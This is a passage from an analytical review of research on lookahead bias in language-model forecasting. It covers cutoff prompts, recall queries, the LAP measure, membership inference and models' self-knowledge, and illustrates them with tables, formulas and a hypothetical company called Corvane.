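An instruction to forget works better when the question asks directly about what should be forgotten. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) compares direct questions, such as who the US president is, with 689 "counterfactual" questions, whose answers changed because of an event that the question does not mention. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, although the pandemic delayed them until 2021. Three models gave the answer that fitted the cutoff to 82.5% of the direct questions but only 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the models were clearly keeping to the answer they remembered. Two reasoning models did better, with about 50% for o3 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1.

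In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised these scores with two short additions to the prompt. In self-recall, the model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff. In question-recall, it first writes a sentence about relevant facts and their years. The researchers gave each question four options and kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. The hard score counts only the answer that fits the cutoff, such as 2020 for the Olympics. The soft score counts any answer except the real outcome.

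| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B, hard / soft (%) | GPT-4o, hard / soft (%) | gpt-oss-120b, hard / soft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0 / 51.4 | 50.5 / 56.7 | 61.6 / 68.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 / 41.6 | 25.1 / 28.6 | 61.2 / 67.4 |
| With self-recall | 53.2 / 65.5 | 64.6 / 77.2 | 68.4 / 77.6 |
| With self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6 / 65.1 | 66.4 / 74.0 | 70.2 / 81.9 |

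Random guessing would score 25% on the hard measure and 75% on the soft one, so GPT-4o's soft score of 77.2% is barely better than chance. The improvement in the hard scores is evidence that models followed the instructions better. But GPT-4o scored 14.4% in the earlier paper with the same basic instruction and 50.5% here, so the answer options and the choice of questions affect the score at least as much as the new prompts do.

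The answer key can also be wrong. One question asks who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea hosted it after Morocco withdrew, and the expected answer for a 2010 cutoff is Morocco. But African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model with no information from after 2010 would have no record of that choice.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Combining both kinds of recall raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "no" would also have scored well. Adding events from before the cutoff would fix this.

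### Role-play and ignorance

A model that answers worse after an instruction may still know the outcome and be pretending not to. Some of the successes in Asai and colleagues' study clearly involve such pretending. Asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, a model whose knowledge supposedly ended in 2020 described the parliamentary vote of June 2021, noted that it could not know about it, and answered "no". In another case, a model limited to 2004 replied that YouTube had not yet introduced its Partner Program, although YouTube did not exist until 2005. Both answers count as correct, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee forgetting.

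Numerical forecasts rarely reveal whether a model is only pretending not to know what happened. When both prompts imposed the 2010 cutoff, GPT-4o's growth forecasts for later quarters were too high by 0.58 points on average. An economist in 2010 who expected growth to return to its old rate might have made the same error, but so might a model that knew the actual figures and moved its forecasts away from them.

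*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried to catch such evasion by checking whether forecasts that followed instructions were also sensible. It asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies one year ahead, and counted a forecast within 3% of the real price as leakage. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to ignore later information cut its leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%. But its forecasts also moved much further from those of human analysts, as the average distance rose from 72 to 491.

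This could mean that GPT-4o was giving almost any number except the one it had memorized, or that it was forecasting almost as if it had never learned the price. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20 for 1 in mid-2022, and most of the forecasts started before then, so a forecaster who did not foresee the splits would have named prices about 20 times too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage fell from 36.2% to 5.9% while its distance from the analysts hardly changed (78 and 85). A forecaster without hindsight should behave this way, but a good enough imitation would look the same.

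### Obeying a date requires chronology

A model can follow the instruction "use nothing from after 2016" only if it can identify which of its facts date from after 2016. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this by having models order events that they could demonstrably recall. GPT-4.1 put two US presidents in the right order 96% of the time, but it ordered ten without a mistake only 36% of the time and never ordered thirty without a mistake. Most of its lists were nearly right, with rank correlations above 0.95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort, ordered lists of every length perfectly.

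Filtering is closer than sorting alone to what a model must do to obey a cutoff. When the models had to select the presidents who met a condition about Ohio or Virginia before sorting them, GPT-4.1 never chose the right set in 100 attempts. Claude chose it twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it.

A model with only an approximate sense of dates should make most of its mistakes near the cutoff. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models for the exact dates of unforeseeable events, such as disasters, that the models could recall. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o gave the real date for 38.0% of events when the cutoff was a week before the event, 9.5% when it was a month before and 3.5% when it was a year before. The gap is only one day when a model forecasts Corvane's shares for the next day.

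*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes taking this judgment away from the model. Its system, TimeSPEC, splits the reasoning behind a forecast into separate claims, checks the date of each one, and bases the forecast only on claims that pass. This should help with facts the model has misdated, but it may not catch an outcome that influences which claims the model chooses without appearing in any of them. Poor chronology cannot be the whole problem, because the reasoning models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* had the larger gaps, and reasoning makes models good at putting events in order.

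## Measuring recall directly and linking it to forecasts

With altered reports, masks and false dates, researchers infer memory from how a forecast changes. A recall query tests memory directly by asking the model for the outcome without supplying the report or any other evidence. For Corvane, the question would be whether the shares rose or fell on March 4, 2022. A model could guess one answer correctly, but a model that gets nearly all of several hundred such questions right must have learned the outcomes in training.

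Altered scenarios can show that a forecast does not depend on the report, and recall queries can help explain why. Suppose a model still answers "rise" after reading that Corvane made a loss. If it also answers "rise" to the recall query, memory is a likely cause. If it answers "unknown", a general bias towards "rise" becomes a more likely explanation, although a failure to recall does not prove that the memory is absent. *Profit Mirage* and the benchmark rta-bench-1 included recall queries alongside their trading tests.

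### Recalling numbers

Numbers make good recall queries because they are hard to guess. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value and a confidence from 0 to 100. For index levels and prices they measured the mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. For series that are already percentages, such as unemployment, they used the average absolute difference in percentage points.

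| Series | Error, January 1990 to September 2023 | Error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Dow Jones index, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Monthly change in payroll employment | 66.30% | 97.44% |

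The errors after the cutoff indicate how well the model does without memory. Unemployment moves slowly, so even a guess made without memory is off by only about a quarter of a point, and the error of 0.03 should be judged against that. The payroll error was 0.00% from October 2014 to September 2023, so the average over the whole period understates how well the model recalls those nine years. A researcher should therefore measure recall for the same years as the backtest.

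Results varied widely between companies. The average error for month-end share prices was 0.37% for Meta and 36.44% for Apple, though Apple's fell to 5.89% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older data are more diluted in the training text. Share splits may also contribute. Apple has split its shares several times, and GPT-4o's answers were on average 35% too low, which would happen if it sometimes gave prices adjusted for later splits. Even without the extra prices, the answers got the direction of Apple's monthly move right 72.6% of the time, so large errors in price level can coexist with useful recall of direction.

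Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 3.5, asking for each quarterly figure ten times and averaging the answers. For the 2010s, the root-mean-square error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production. The model's answers tracked the booms and recessions in the last two series but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. Errors were much larger for the 1950s (13.45 points for industrial production), partly because the economy was more volatile then. Errors also roughly doubled in the year before the April 2024 cutoff, probably because less had been written about those months when the training data were collected.

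The model's errors contain later information. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth and revise it afterwards. Crane and colleagues expressed the model's answers as a weighted average of the two figures. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the revised figure still had a weight of 0.34. A model told to imitate a forecaster of 2005 would therefore rely partly on figures published later.

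They also tested whether the model mixes in the following quarter. They asked for growth in quarter t, told the model to use nothing from later, and computed

$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \text{SPF}^{\,t}_{t+1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the recall error, and $\omega_{t+1}$ is the amount by which growth in the next quarter differed from the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. That surprise was hard to predict in quarter t, so it should be unrelated to the recall error. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the recalled figure for the current quarter was 0.16 points higher for each extra point of surprise growth in the next quarter. The relation appears only after controlling for current, past and expected growth, and Crane and colleagues rightly call the evidence preliminary. If the result holds up, a poor score on a recall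 test does not rule out leakage from later data, because a model can get a quarter's figure wrong by mixing in what came next.

A recall query can also elicit reasoning. In an example from Crane and colleagues, a model asked for growth in the last quarter of 1945 reasoned about the end of the war and the return to peacetime production, and settled on −3.5%. Asking for a single-word answer leaves the model less room to reason.

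### Lookahead propensity

Numerical recall describes what a model knows about a series. To connect memory with forecasts, Gao and colleagues needed a separate recall score for each forecast. Their query for Kodak asks whether the closing price on July 29, 2020 went up or down from the previous trading day. It tells the model to rely only on what it recalls about Kodak on that date, to answer "unknown" if it recalls nothing, and to reply with exactly one word. The researchers then read off the probabilities that Llama-3.3-70B assigns to the three permitted words. Lookahead propensity (LAP) is the total for the two definite answers, and a companion measure gives their direction:

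$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}), \qquad U - D = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down}).$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 for "up", 0.3 for "down" and 0.1 for "unknown", LAP is 0.9 and U − D is 0.3. For Kodak, both are almost exactly 1. LAP measures how much probability the model gives to "up" or "down" rather than "unknown", whether or not the answer is right.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of forecast. In one, the model rated Bloomberg headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price, and the outcome was the next day's return. In the other, it read the start of an earnings call and predicted whether the company would raise its capital spending, and the outcome was spending as a share of assets two quarters later. For Amazon, the model gave a probability of about 0.97 that spending would rise in the third quarter of 2020, and it rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of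 assets.

Average LAP was 0.41 for share prices before the December 2023 cutoff, with a peak of 0.88 in 2020, but only 0.03 for capital spending. None of the 7,806 share-price queries about 2024 had a LAP above 0.0001. This drop is strong evidence that the score depends on what the training data covered.

The evidence that the model remembers the outcomes correctly is weaker. On the half of cases with higher LAP, a one-unit increase in U − D was associated with a next-day return 0.306 points higher. If the model always recalled the right direction with certainty, that figure would be roughly the average size of a daily move, which is at least 0.85 points according to the published distribution of returns. The recalled directions are therefore informative, but the model is evidently often wrong when it gives a definite direction. On the half with lower LAP, the recalled directions had no detectable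 relation to returns.

### The regression

The main test asks whether forecasts are more accurate where LAP is higher:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi F_{i,t} + \eta\,\text{LAP}_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(F_{i,t} \times \text{LAP}_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}.$$

The return of company i on the next day is $r_{i,t+1}$, and $F_{i,t}$ is the forecast, coded as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ remove the average return of each company and each day, and u is the remainder. The coefficient of interest is δ, on the interaction term. A model that uses only the headline should forecast no better on days whose outcomes it has memorised. If δ is positive, the forecast is more strongly related to returns on those days, as one would expect if the model's memory of outcomes influences it.

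For headlines, φ was 0.141 and δ was 0.162. Moving from "neutral" to "good" was therefore associated with a return 0.141 points higher on a day with a LAP of zero and 0.303 points higher on a day with a LAP of one. The result barely changed when Gao and colleagues also controlled for the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its own rating of the headline.

The formal argument uses Sarkar and Vafa's split of the outcome into a predictable part μ and a surprise ε, and assumes that the forecast is

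$$\hat{\mu} = \mu + \gamma L \varepsilon.$$

L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, for which LAP stands in, and γ is the extent to which it uses that memory in the forecast. If γ is zero, memory has no effect, however much the model has stored. The slope of outcomes on forecasts is then

$$\beta(L) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma L \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma^2 L^2 \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

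where $\sigma_\mu^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the two parts. The slope is 1 without contamination and greater than 1 when γL lies between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues claim only to detect whether γ is positive and do not estimate its size.

The table gives the results before and after the cutoff. The post-cutoff effect per standard deviation of LAP is the published interaction coefficient times the published standard deviation.

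| Forecast | Observations | Effect of the forecast alone (points) | Extra effect per standard deviation of LAP (points) | t-statistic of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, before | 91,357 | 0.209 | 0.067 | 3.64 |
| Share prices, after | 7,568 | 0.436 | 0.058 | 1.06 |
| Capital spending, before | 106,994 | 0.547 | 0.065 | 2.01 |
| Capital spending, after | 6,744 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 1.35 |

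Before the cutoff, a one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the effect of the forecast by about 32% for share prices and 12% for capital spending. After the cutoff, neither interaction between LAP and the forecast was statistically significant, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the memory effect disappearing.

The fourth column makes that interpretation doubtful. The estimated effects were about as large as before relative to the tiny variation in LAP that remained, and they lost significance largely because the samples were much smaller. Differences of a few millionths in LAP cannot reflect memories of 2024, but they might reflect how prominent a company is, and a prominence effect would produce this pattern. U − D also predicted capital spending after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, even though the model had nothing to recall. That regression compares companies within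 broad industries instead of each company with itself, so the leftover probabilities may be higher for companies that always invest heavily.

### The discussant's objections

In *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, presented at a conference in May 2026, Jingyu He welcomed the test but objected that LAP comes from a different prompt than the forecast. A model may recall an outcome when asked about it and still base its forecast on the headline. The Kodak example is ambiguous because the model rated the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" good with a confidence of 1.0, as a reader with no memory of the event would have done.

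The opposite error is also possible, because a headline may prompt a memory that a date alone does not. In another test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o received about nine undated front-page headlines from a single issue of *The Wall Street Journal*. It named the exact date for 47.0% of issues from before its cutoff and 7.9% of later issues. Headlines seem to be a strong cue, so a forecast with a low LAP may still rely on memory.

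Another objection concerns the proof. If a model remembers every outcome perfectly and fully uses that memory, its forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1, the same as for a model with no memory. The interaction can therefore be zero when contamination is worst. In the June 2026 version, Gao and colleagues explicitly exclude this case and require that the slope not fall as LAP rises. That condition is demanding. If the predictable part has 1% of the variance of the surprise, the slope peaks at about 5.5 when γL is only 0.09, then falls back towards 1 as γL increases.

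This problem is less serious for the headline results than for the theory, because the headline forecasts are coded as −1, 0 or 1 and don't grow larger as memory improves. With perfect recall, the slope would be roughly the average daily move, which is at least 0.85 points. That is far above the 0.141 at a LAP of zero, so the interaction would be strongly positive. The problem is a real risk when a model forecasts the return itself.

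The hardest objection to dismiss is that LAP may measure prominence rather than recall. High-LAP cases tend to involve large companies, crises and heavy news coverage. In a volatile year such as 2020, price moves are larger, so a correct reading of a headline goes with a larger return even if the model remembers nothing. Removing each day's average return doesn't solve this, because the differences between companies stay the same size. Gao and colleagues answer that a prominence effect should persist at least partly after the training cutoff, but their post-cutoff samples are too small to rule one out.

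The discussant proposed checks that would give stronger evidence. One is to compute LAP for the wrong date or company. If Kodak's LAP for another day in 2020 strengthens the forecast just as much, memory of July 29 is not the reason. Another is to mask the company's name and see whether the forecast moves away from the recalled direction. The June version reports neither check. A cautious researcher can also use the effect at a LAP of zero, which for headlines was about two thirds of the overall effect (0.141 compared with 0.209). The forecast's effect was larger in 2024, when LAP was practically zero, than in the earlier years, so at least part of the model's ability to predict returns does not depend on remembered outcomes.

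### When memory helps legitimately

An analyst forecasting Corvane's shares in March 2022 would want to know how the shares reacted to the company's profits in 2019 and 2020. A model's memory of those reactions is legitimate background knowledge, and only its memory of what happened after the forecast date is contamination. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) studied whether models that better remember similar events from before the forecast date also make better forecasts.

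They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that were settled in 2023 and 2024. The models gave an outcome if they remembered one, along with supporting facts. The Recall Fidelity Score is the average of these grades:

- 0 if the recalled outcome is wrong;
- 0.5 if the outcome is right but the supporting facts or reasoning contain clear errors;
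- 1 if the outcome is right and the facts are consistent with the record.

If the model recalled nothing, Bhaskara and colleagues left the answer ungraded or, in some analyses, counted it as zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the facts with a web search. To illustrate approximate recall, they describe a model that recalls Anna Sawai's Emmy win but gives the date as September 22 instead of September 15. But they instructed the checker to flag dates that were wrong by months or years, not days, so this answer would probably have scored 1. The score therefore separates right outcomes from wrong ones better than it measures precision.

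The models also forecast questions that were still open, with closing dates from September 2026 onwards. For each open question, Bhaskara and colleagues found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and averaged the model's grades on them to get a local recall score. When they compared different models on the same open question, an increase from 0 to 1 in this score went with a forecast about 4.5 percentage points closer to the market price. The squared distance also fell significantly, but the log loss did not change detectably. The relation did not appear when they compared different questions within a subject area.

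A model can be closer to the market price without being more accurate, because the price isn't the outcome. A larger result in the paper is based on outcomes, and there local recall predicts a lower Brier score. But according to the appendix, those questions were among the settled ones, whose answers the models could have remembered, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting.

False memories seem to harm forecasts more than missing ones do. In a regression that separated types of recall, forecasts were considerably worse when a higher share of memories about the ten similar questions were wrong, and slightly worse when a higher share were missing. The regression again used the Brier score as its measure of forecast quality, so its data probably also come from settled questions.

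Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational. A model may both recall past events better and forecast better because its training data covered the subject well, without using any particular memory. Even so, treating all memory as contamination would be a mistake. For example, a filter that drops every company the model recognises would discard the cases where the model has the most legitimate knowledge.

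The same point complicates LAP. A model that has learned a lot about a company may be both more likely to give a definite answer about a given date and better at interpreting the company's news. The interaction would then be positive even if the forecast used no information from the future. Computing LAP for earlier dates, as in the discussant's check, would help to separate this general familiarity from recall of later events.

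### Models' poor knowledge of what they know

LAP relies on the model to answer "unknown" when it does not remember the outcome. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one question, the model picks the correct value from a short list. In a second, each value on the list appears twice, once as an answer the model claims to know and once as a guess.

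To keep easy guesses from counting as knowledge, they measured accuracy only on the numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would fail, together with the Federal Reserve decisions. On these 1,340 facts, guessing gives about 27%. If a model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy a is q + 0.27(1 − q), so

$$q = \frac{a - 0.27}{0.73}.$$

The third column applies this correction to the published accuracies.

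| Model | Correct (%) | Known, allowing for guesses (%) | Claims to know (%) | Correct when it denies knowing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 67 | 38 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 37 | 28 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 32 | 20 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 22 | 48 | 29 |

GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but picked the correct value, $55.51, as its guess. Every model in the table was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know, so the claims do contain some information. The gap between knowledge and claims is only approximate, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracies cover only 1,340. A model can also pick the right value by extrapolating a trend, without recalling it.

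Removing the facts that a model reports knowing does not remove all recall from a backtest. This filter kept 46% of the facts from before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-5 still got 75% of those right, compared with 33% of later facts. Stated confidence is no better as a filter. In numerical tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence had a correlation of only −0.14 with its error on the S&P 500.

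Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind the LAP results, errs in the other direction. By the benchmark's rule, its actual knowledge of these facts ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its claimed knowledge lasted until the first quarter of 2023. LAP also reflects claimed knowledge, because it rises whenever the model favors a definite answer over "unknown". If the same gap exists for daily share prices, much of the LAP for 2022 may come from confident guesses. Gao and colleagues validated the recalled directions on all years together, so their results don't show whether this happened. Repeating that validation year by year would show when the model's answers stop containing real information.

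### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data without asking the model questions. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words, on the theory that these are higher for text the model was trained on. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to use it to filter out contaminated forecasts and concluded that it did not work.

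The researchers applied five methods to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about 50 large US companies from 2019 to mid-2024. For a given date, some models had training data that reached that far and others did not. The researchers measured the chance that a method would give a higher score to a model from the first group than to one from the second. With raw scores, this chance was high, reaching 0.99 for the best method. But models differ in the probabilities they assign to text in general, and the raw scores mostly reflected differences between models. After the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the figure fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

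A combined score included the distance between the date and the model's cutoff. The researchers had used the same cutoff to define which dates counted as seen, so the score was guaranteed to look as if it detected memorisation perfectly. Roy and colleagues point out that LAP avoids this circularity because its formula doesn't use the cutoff.

Filtering forecasts by these scores did not improve risk-adjusted returns after trading costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better. The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filter. The authors withdrew that claim after finding that they had deducted trading costs only from the competing strategies and had treated dates three weeks apart as consecutive trading days. The corrected test covers 277 days, and they estimate that detecting an effect of the observed size would take about 862 days, so a small benefit remains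 possible.

Larger models memorise more, so membership inference might work better on them. It still would not show whether the model had learned the outcome from other articles about the same event.

### A portfolio built from memories

A recall query can also provide a benchmark for a whole trading strategy. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o nearly 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, with their dates removed, and asked whether each would strengthen or weaken the country's currency. A strategy that bought the two currencies with the best balance of good and bad news and sold the two with the worst had a yearly Sharpe ratio above 0.7.

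To test whether memory explained this, Izadyar built a "pure hindsight portfolio" from what the model could remember about monthly currency returns. If the strategy's profits came from the same memories, the two portfolios should tend to gain and lose in the same months, but their returns were unrelated. This test complements LAP because it compares the strategy's actual returns with those that memory would have produced, and it doesn't require access to the model's word probabilities.

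The comparison is informative only if GPT-4o remembers currency returns well. If it recalled them poorly when asked directly, the hindsight portfolio would be close to random, and its returns would be unrelated to those of almost any strategy. The hindsight portfolio's own profit therefore matters. If it is large, the model clearly remembers the outcomes, and a lack of correlation is good evidence that the strategy doesn't use those memories.

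Izadyar's other checks support the same conclusion. The model named the correct year of each release only 5.6% of the time on average, not far above the 3.4% expected from choosing among 29 years at random. GPT-3.5 also did not fall behind GPT-4o in the two years covered only by GPT-4o's training data. A strategy based on remembered returns should have lost much of its advantage once the training data ended, although two years of monthly returns give this comparison limited statistical power.
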